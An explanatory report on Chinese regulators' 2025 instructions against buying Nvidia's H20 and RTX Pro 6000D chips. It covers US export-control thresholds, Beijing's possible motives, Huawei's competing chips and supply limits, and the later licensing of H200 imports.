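# China's 2025 instruction to companies to stop buying Nvidia's China-specific chips

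## What did Chinese regulators tell companies, and about which chips?

In mid-September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders for it. Nvidia, an American company and the leading designer of AI chips, had built the chip for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to stay within US export limits. Earlier that summer Chinese officials had pressed companies to avoid the H20, an older Nvidia chip made for China in the same way. The United States had restricted AI chip exports to China since 2022 but was willing to allow sales of both chips.

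The CAC has published neither instruction. Outsiders know about them from news reports that cite unnamed people, and these reports differ on how far the instructions went and how much Chinese companies had wanted the newer chip.

### AI chips and the two jobs they do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly repeated multiplication and addition. Companies buy these chips for training, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. One chip can do both, but the bottleneck tends to differ. Processing power usually limits training, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data travels between the chip's memory and its processor.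 A chip with modest processing power and fast memory may therefore be a poor buy for training but a very good one for inference.

Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that developers now use inference to generate synthetic training data and as a step in reinforcement learning. Newer "reasoning" models can also use far more computation for each answer. The US rules of 2022 and 2023 predate this shift and set no limit on memory bandwidth, and Nvidia designed the H20 to take advantage of that omission.

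### How Nvidia fitted the H20 to the 2023 rule

In October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the goal as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. The first rule set limits on processing performance and on the speed of data exchange between chips. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that Nvidia designed its first China-specific chips to stay within the second limit. These were the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. They were still good enough for serious training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months.

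The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, closed this route in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on connections and judged chips by two other numbers. One is total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

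MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Data sheets by convention count each of these as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The score is therefore the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of bits in each input. Chips calculate faster with short, imprecise numbers than with long ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes their speeds easier to compare. If a chip's number formats still give different scores, the highest counts.

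The other number is performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The area includes only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors and excludes separate memory stacks. CSET treats density as a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting the power of a restricted chip by purchasing a larger number of smaller ones. Lowering the performance limit would also have caught small chips, but it would have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips that, in CSET's reading, the government did not want to control.

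For data-center chips the two numbers combine into four tests. A chip that meets any one of them falls under the rule.

| What a sale to China requires | Total processing performance | Performance density | The H20 (2,368 and 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | any | Performance too low |
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density too low |
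| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Performance too low, by 32 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density too low |

Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the number of bits gives a score of 2,368 in both cases (296 × 8 and 148 × 16), which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a density of 2.9, which implies a processor area of about 817 square millimetres.

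Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, a commentary for the think tank ECIPE, describes the H20 as a stripped-down version of the H100. The rule counts the entire area of the processor, so lowering a large chip's performance also lowers its density. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance score of 2,368 into 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the fourth test would have applied. The H20 is larger than that, so the test did not apply, and Nvidia could sell the chip to China without a licence or advance notice.

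Neither formula includes memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked type that feeds data to the processor quickly, with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second. IFP, again drawing on SemiAnalysis, estimates that the H20 performs about 20% better than the H100 at inference. The H100 is much better for training, but the US does not let Nvidia sell it in China.

### The memory limit of April 2025 and the RTX Pro 6000D

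On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covers any other circuit that achieves the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, which IFP converts to about 1.3 million chips. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments for the quarter, and H20 sales of $4.6 billion.

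The next chip for China therefore had to have slower memory. In May, Reuters reported that Nvidia would base it on the RTX Pro 6000D and use conventional GDDR7 memory instead of HBM (*Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China*, carried by Tuoi Tre News). Reuters' sources expected it to cost $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20.

The limit on memory speed is less certain, because Nvidia's disclosure defines it by reference to the H20 and gives no number. The investment bank Jefferies estimated a cap of 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second, and the brokerage GF Securities forecast that the new chip would reach about 1.7, just within that cap. Both figures come from a Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia To Launch Cheaper Blackwell AI Chip For China*. They predate the launch by about two months, so the exact margin is a guess. As with the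 H20, Nvidia's approach was to identify what the government measures and stay just under the limit.

On those forecasts, the new chip was worse value for anyone who mainly wanted fast memory. It would cost about $3,800 to $4,700 for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with roughly $2,500 to $3,000 for the H20. This comparison ignores processing power, and buyers with other needs might have judged the chips differently, but the H20's strength had been inference.

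Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describes the RTX Pro 6000D as a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI, while Reuters' sources called it a server-class processor. The distinction matters somewhat legally because, under the 2023 rule, a chip not designed or marketed for data centers is exempt from all four tests unless its total processing performance is at least 4,800. It is unclear whether Nvidia relied on this exemption.

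### The H20 comes back, and Chinese officials object

The H20 was off the Chinese market for about three months. On 15 July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the announcement. The US government later asked for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 6000D the same month, so by late July it had two chips to offer Chinese buyers.

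On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia over an alleged "backdoor" (a hidden means of access) in the H20. In August the CAC, the economic planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) approached Nvidia's customers.

Reports differ on what Chinese regulators told companies about Nvidia's H20 chip. *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China* (Kumar, 13 August) summarizes three accounts. Reuters reported that officials called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others to explain their H20 purchases and discouraged further use, especially in government or national-security projects, but did not order anyone to stop buying. Bloomberg reported that official notices urged several companies to avoid using the H20 for national-security work by either state enterprises or private firms. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told ByteDance,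 Alibaba and Tencent to suspend H20 purchases altogether. *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025), a briefing from the consultancy Trivium China, similarly reports that the CAC told more than a dozen companies at a meeting to halt their purchases.

These accounts may all be accurate. Officials from several agencies spoke to several companies, probably in different words, and a company whose own regulator tells it to "avoid" the chips may well report being told to "stop" buying them.

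This vagueness is typical of window guidance, the usual name for informal, unpublished instructions that Chinese regulators expect companies to follow. A legal ban has a text that sets out what it covers, whom it binds and when it takes effect, and lawyers can argue about the wording. The US rule that shaped the H20, for example, fills more than fifty pages of the Federal Register and specifies which parts of a chip count towards its area. Window guidance may be nothing more than an official speaking at a meeting. Companies comply anyway because they will soon need the same regulator's goodwill for something else. The regulator can press some companies harder than others, or drop the matter without announcing a change of policy. Outsiders cannot look up what the instruction covers or whether it still applies.

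### The September instruction

The instruction on the RTX Pro 6000D seems to have been firmer. On 17 September the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the CAC had that week told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. The newspaper called the order stronger than the guidance on the H20, in a passage that Reuters quoted and that appears in Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips*. Days earlier, China had accused Nvidia of violating its anti-monopoly law.

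The Financial Times first reported that companies were to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, but later removed the word "all". Bloomberg's summary of the story, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), notes the change in a correction. A ban on all Nvidia AI chips would have covered the H20 and presumably any chips Nvidia later designed for China. The corrected version is still imprecise, because its opening line refers to Nvidia AI chips in general and a specific model appears only in the details.

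The broader account continued to circulate after the correction. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* said that regulators had banned the biggest companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D. By December, IFP was writing that China had banned imports of both the H20 and the newer RTX Pro 6000D. The September reports describe a narrower instruction to particular buyers about tests and orders, and they mention no import restrictions.

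About eight hours after that correction, Bloomberg reported, citing its own sources, that companies had been told to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel existing orders. The sources asked for anonymity because the decision "isn't public". The story names no other chip, and its account of the order matches that of the Financial Times. Both outlets therefore reported the narrow version, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. Nvidia, Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

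That is decent evidence of which agency acted, in which week and against which chip. It is much weaker evidence of which other companies received the order, whether any of them got it in writing, and whether it replaced the August guidance on the H20 or added to it. It seems more likely to have added to the guidance, as none of the September reports suggests that officials had relented on the H20.

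The reports also differ on how many sales Nvidia lost because of the instruction. Earlier the same week, Reuters had described demand for the chip as "lukewarm", with some major technology firms choosing not to order it. The Financial Times wrote that several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands and had begun testing and verification with Nvidia's server suppliers. Bloomberg gave a similar figure.

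The two accounts can both be true, since some large companies can decline a chip while others test it, and a company that indicates it will buy has not yet bought. It is also unclear whether "tens of thousands" means each company or all of them together. Either way, the sums look small next to H20 sales. Fifty thousand chips at $8,000, the top of the forecast price range, would cost $400 million, less than a tenth of what Nvidia took from H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April. Demand therefore seems to have been lukewarm. If so, the CAC was forbidding a purchase that many of the companies could do without, and their compliance in September is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban on a chip they badly wanted.

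Nvidia had responded to the August campaign that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure". On 12 August, China's foreign ministry said it hoped the United States would help keep the global chip supply chain stable. By September, Nvidia had already removed all China sales from its third-quarter forecast. Asked about the Financial Times report at a briefing in London, Huang did not dispute that the order existed. He said he was "disappointed" but that the company would be patient, as China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out". He expected to see President Trump at a state banquet that evening.

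## Why did Beijing refuse the chips, and could Chinese chips replace them?

The CAC has not published a reason for its September instruction. The available evidence is its public statement about the H20, anonymous accounts of how officials reacted that summer, and rules on which chips Chinese data centers may use. This evidence suggests five possible motives: fear that the United States could track the chips or switch them off, offence at a remark by the US commerce secretary, a wish to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, bargaining with Washington, and the weakness of the chips on offer. Several may have applied at once, since at least three agencies took part. The wish to guarantee customers has the best evidence, because the government reportedly turned it into a rule that applies regardless of which chips Nvidia sells.

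Chinese chips could only partly replace the Nvidia chips Beijing refused. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 was much faster than the H20 at arithmetic but had somewhat less memory bandwidth. The bigger problem was making enough Chinese chips.

### The backdoor allegation

The only reason the CAC has given publicly is security, and that was for the H20. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, sets out the CAC's argument. Some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions, and American AI experts, whom the CAC did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The CAC therefore asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence.

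The American proposals were real. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that two House members, one from each party, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require high-end chips to contain mechanisms for detecting smuggling, but it had not advanced by August. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) also reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring location checks to ensure that advanced chips are not in "countries of concern".

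Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

The CAC published no technical finding to contradict this. Its stated grounds, what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia might be able to build, are not evidence about the H20. Location checks are also an odd thing to fear in a chip that Washington has agreed to sell to China. Remote shutdown is a more reasonable worry, because a buyer cannot easily prove that a chip lacks this feature, and a future US law might require it. China's Ministry of State Security had warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips.

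Beijing has acted on such fears before. In 2023 the CAC reviewed Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them. Geopolitechs notes that the Nvidia summons was a lesser step than a formal review.

### The "addicted" remark

On 15 July, two weeks before the summons, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC why the H20 was returning to China. He said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack here means Nvidia's chips and the software and tools developers build on, above all Nvidia's CUDA.

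Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, summarizing the Financial Times, says that Chinese officials found the comments "insulting" and that the CAC, NDRC and MIIT responded by pushing harder for Chinese chips. The CAC halted new H20 orders pending a national security review, and the NDRC asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

It is hard to tell how much Beijing was reacting to the insult in Lutnick's remark and how much to what it revealed. He had said on television that the sales were meant to create dependence, and even an official who took no offence could see that as a reason to steer companies elsewhere. Beijing had been trying to favour Chinese chips since before the interview, so the remark probably explains the timing of the August campaign better than its aim.

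### Guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers

Chinese chipmakers need customers for feedback as well as revenue. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes in its software and its next designs. Huawei needs the same help from Chinese AI companies. A company that can buy Nvidia's H20 has less reason to put up with the faults in Huawei's chips, so Huawei learns less about those faults.

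The government had begun to secure this demand before the September instruction. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators*, citing the South China Morning Post, says that operators nationwide must get more than half their chips from Chinese producers. The requirement reportedly grew out of guidelines for Shanghai, which set the same share as a target for 2025. Kahn (2025), in *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure*, describes a narrower rule that covers only publicly owned data centers. That rule would not cover data centers owned by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are private companies.

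A stricter rule followed in the autumn. Data centers that receive government money may use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global as *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips*. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025) adds that any state funding brings a new project under the rule.

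This is the strongest evidence about Beijing's motive. The rule covers all foreign AI chips, so the faults of the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D do not explain it. An insult is also an unlikely reason, because removing installed hardware is expensive. Security would also explain the rule, at least for state facilities, but a quota of just over 50% is harder to justify on those grounds because it allows almost half the chips to come from abroad.

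### Bargaining, and the Mellanox case

On 15 September, in the same week as the CAC's instruction, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law, and it opened a further investigation. The case concerns Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025), the regulator had approved the purchase in 2020 on conditions, because it feared that the merger could restrict competition in markets such as GPU accelerators, and its preliminary finding was that Nvidia had violated that decision.

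The announcement came as American and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). Kahn adds that the regulator had opened the case in December 2024, days after the United States tightened controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment. The weekend before the finding, China also opened an anti-dumping investigation into other American chips.

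Washington had already treated the H20 as something to trade. Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025) quotes Lutnick linking the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. China's commerce ministry denied that the sales had resumed at China's request, according to Geopolitechs. The denial may be true, but Beijing would also have had reason to issue it if it wanted to avoid giving something in return.

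Window guidance is useful for bargaining because officials can drop it without publicly backing down. But the evidence for this motive is mostly timing, and it doesn't show whether Beijing wanted better chips, lower tariffs or something else in return.

### Weak products

On 10 August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster also criticised the H20 itself, according to the Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*. It said the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it.

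This explanation fits the RTX Pro 6000D better, since that chip had conventional memory and met lukewarm demand. A headline on the hardware site Wccftech about a test of the card lists 17% fewer cores, 14% less memory and lower clock speeds. The explanation fits the H20 poorly, because Chinese companies had ordered huge numbers of them before the April restriction. Regulators also don't normally need to ban purchases that no one wants to make.

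The five motives lead to different expectations about what Beijing would do next, especially if Nvidia could offer something better.

| Main motive | Response to a stronger Nvidia chip | Other conduct to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of tracking or shutdown | Refuse it for sensitive uses, however fast it is | A formal security review, and similar treatment of other American chips |
| Offence at Lutnick | Accept it once relations improve | Pressure fades within months |
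| Demand for Chinese chips | Allow limited numbers where Chinese chips fall short | Quotas that tighten as Chinese output grows |
| Bargaining | Accept it as part of a deal | Pressure that rises and falls with trade talks |
| Weak products | Accept it | No lasting rules against foreign chips |

The ban in state-funded data centers is evidence against the idea that Beijing refused the chips mainly because it was offended or because they were weak. The H200, which Washington later agreed to license, was a better test of the other possible motives.

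### Were the Chinese chips good enough?

Before the September instruction, regulators called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their AI chips compared with Nvidia's China-specific ones. The Financial Times attributes this to one unnamed person, in a passage quoted in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (Bishop, 2025). The regulators reportedly concluded that Chinese processors matched or exceeded the Nvidia chips that export controls allowed. They relied at least partly on companies with an interest in the answer, although Alibaba and Baidu also buy chips and would suffer from a bad decision.

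US rules had limited the H20's arithmetic performance, so a Chinese chip could match it on that measure and still be far behind Nvidia's best products. The table compares the H20 with three of Huawei's Ascend chips, using Epoch AI's figures for the Huawei chips.

| | H20 | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | Ascend 950DT (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 12,800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
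| Memory | 96 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The two 950 chips each perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,000 by 8 gives a score of 8,000. The 910C's score is inferred from Epoch AI's production estimates, which equate Huawei's expected 2026 output with 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. About 1.07 million of the Huawei chips are 950s, each worth roughly half an H100, so together they equal about 535,000 H100s. The 430,000 910Cs make up the remaining 345,000, so each is worth about 0.8 of an H100.

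On paper, the 910C had more than five times the H20's arithmetic performance, so it should have been much better for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed.

Inference is more complicated because it has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's request all at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data it moves. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and has to read the model's weights from memory for each step. Reading 80 gigabytes of weights takes at least 20 milliseconds on an H20, 25 on a 910C and 50 on a 950PR. A chip that serves many users at once can use each reading for all of them, so arithmetic matters more in a busy data center than this example suggests.

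The RTX Pro 6000D would need about 47 milliseconds at its forecast bandwidth of 1.7 terabytes per second. The regulators' reported conclusion therefore looks right when the 910C is compared with the RTX Pro 6000D on bandwidth. It also holds against the H20 for arithmetic and memory size, but the 910C was about 20% slower at the part of inference for which Chinese companies most valued the H20.

### Why training was harder than the figures suggest

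Chinese companies had more trouble using Huawei's chips for training, even though the chips' specifications were most favourable there. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers but still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, citing the Financial Times, says the failure delayed the model.

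A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the exchange is slow, even fast chips sit idle. Software divides the work and times the exchanges, so it has a large effect on how long the chips wait. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, years behind. Epoch notes that even for inference on identical hardware, the choice of software framework can change performance more than tenfold.

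Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next system is meant to join 8,192. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, reports on its blog that Huawei's Xu conceded that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's but called the company's large systems the most powerful in the world. These systems also use a lot of electricity. In a system of 8,192 chips, those far apart have to communicate through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows them down.

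Although one training run on Chinese chips failed at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had reportedly begun to train some models on chips of their own design by September 2025. Use has grown since then, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes Ascend chips as the backbone of many training clusters in China. But *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, but it was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

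### Could China make enough of them?

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chipmakers planned to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026. Huawei, the largest of them, has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, slightly less than double. Its shipments also less than doubled, from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

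Chinese companies had reportedly ordered roughly 1.3 million H20s by early 2025. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's entire 2026 output has more than four times the arithmetic capacity of those orders but only about three quarters of their memory bandwidth. Huawei could therefore replace the lost H20s several times over for work that depends on arithmetic, if its software were good enough, but could not fully replace them for decode, which depends on memory bandwidth.

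Other Chinese companies add to this supply. In IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of shipments, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia still led with 34%. But the research firm TrendForce forecast that all foreign suppliers together would fall to 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

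IDC's number deserves more weight because it counts shipments, while TrendForce's is a forecast made in June. The two also cover different periods and may define the market differently. Unit share is also a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's B300, for example, performs almost seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as an Ascend 950. IDC did not say whether its total for Nvidia included such chips, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

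Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is one limit on Chinese output. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and in the simplest model the yield falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Each Huawei 910C has two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres, while each 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because it was moving production to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose process is less mature. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. The 910C, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia in September 2025, was also partly foreign, since many of its processor dies had come from TSMC in Taiwan and its memory came from South Korea.

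SMIC probably had enough capacity to replace the Taiwanese dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. Cambricon and makers of smartphone chips compete for the rest. Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 AI chips, but its 5% share of the market in the first half comes to only about 100,000.

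HBM is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year will have Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory. That would explain the 950PR's low bandwidth and why Huawei sells it for prefill.

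Even 240,000 may be too many. CXMT, China's largest maker of this type of memory, had aimed to launch its HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that the company had yet to place orders for mass production. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

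The memory shortage is already making Chinese chips more expensive. Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. That is at least $9,300 for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with $2,500 to $3,000 for the H20 in 2025.

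## Did Chinese companies stop buying Nvidia chips?

Chinese companies almost completely stopped buying the H20 but kept buying other Nvidia chips. In 2026 several imported small numbers of the H200, a stronger data-center chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. By October, Chinese customers had ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500s, a workstation card similar in role to the RTX Pro 6000D. Other companies paid high prices on the unofficial market or rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad.

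How many chips companies order, how many the two governments allow and how many arrive are very different numbers. By early December 2026 the reported figures were:

| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from China | Unclear | More than 6 million |
| US permission | Ten companies, at least some for up to 100,000 chips each | Within export limits |
| Chinese permission | Fewer than 200,000 chips in total | A reported signal of approval, with no number |
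| Deliveries to mainland China | About 10,000 each to several companies | Samples due in December, sales from early 2027 |

### H20 sales never restarted

In late August 2025, when Chinese officials were already discouraging H20 purchases, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips to China that quarter if geopolitical issues eased, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

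At $10,000 to $12,000 each, $50 million buys 4,000 to 5,000 H20s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million by early 2025.

The $50 million was also all that Nvidia had earned from the H20 under US licences by then, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). So H20 sales were already low before the September instruction, which concerned a different chip. They had never recovered from the American restriction in April. The August guidance is the most likely reason they stayed low, since Chinese companies had badly wanted the H20 a few months earlier.

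Nvidia kept some business in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia billed $2.8 billion of sales to Chinese addresses in the quarter that ended in July 2025, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier. None of those sales can have come from licensed H20s, so they presumably came from other products, some of which may have been for use outside China.

Huang has said that Nvidia once had almost the whole Chinese market for data-center AI chips and that US restrictions left it with practically none, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). This seems to conflict with IDC's figures, which gave Nvidia 34% of Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026. Huawei's 572,000 chips were 28% of the same market, so Nvidia's 34% would be roughly 700,000 chips. Few of these could be licensed H200s, because hardly any had arrived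 by then. The total might include workstation cards, smuggled chips or older stock, but it is unclear which. Huang's claim seems to describe Nvidia's licensed data-center sales better than what Chinese companies were installing, and it also supported his argument against the controls.

### Washington approved the H200, but Beijing held most of them back

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the US government eased its licensing policy. Officials would review each application individually, subject to security conditions, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

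The arrangement included a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, and the US government could collect the tariff as they entered. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route as a loophole that infuriated supporters of tighter controls.

By May 2026 the United States had reportedly approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Financial Times later reported that companies could buy up to 100,000 H200s each. If all ten had that allowance, the United States had approved the sale of up to a million chips.

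In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the first licensed Nvidia AI chips had reached China, but that shipments were tiny compared with what the licences allowed, according to PCWPlus' *Megérkeztek Kínába az első engedélyezett Nvidia AI-chipek*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also found that more buyers were getting licences while deliveries remained negligible.

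The main obstacle was that Beijing had deliberately restricted H200 purchases (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*, South China Morning Post), but in July it was preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to expect approvals. Each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, all for training. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

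Analysts told Feng's newspaper that the purpose was to ease a bottleneck in training the most advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The H200 was well suited to this because it was still more capable than Chinese alternatives and ran Nvidia's software.

Beijing's handling of the H200 is better evidence of its motives than its refusal of the weaker chips. Officials blocked most H200 imports even though the chip was much more powerful and Trump had offered it after a summit with Xi. Neither poor performance nor bargaining explains that well, though officials may have been hoping for a better offer. They made an exception for training, where Chinese chips did worst, as a government might if it wanted to reserve customers for its own chipmakers. Fear of tracking or remote shutdown could explain the months of refusal, but it doesn't easily explain why officials let the country's leading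 AI companies train models on American chips.

The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 18 August, and a few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Reuters and carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The 10,000 chips were about a tenth of what US rules allowed each company to buy.

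Regulators told the companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) also reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Companies could in principle have installed the chips in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Many of the chips might therefore only be stored there.

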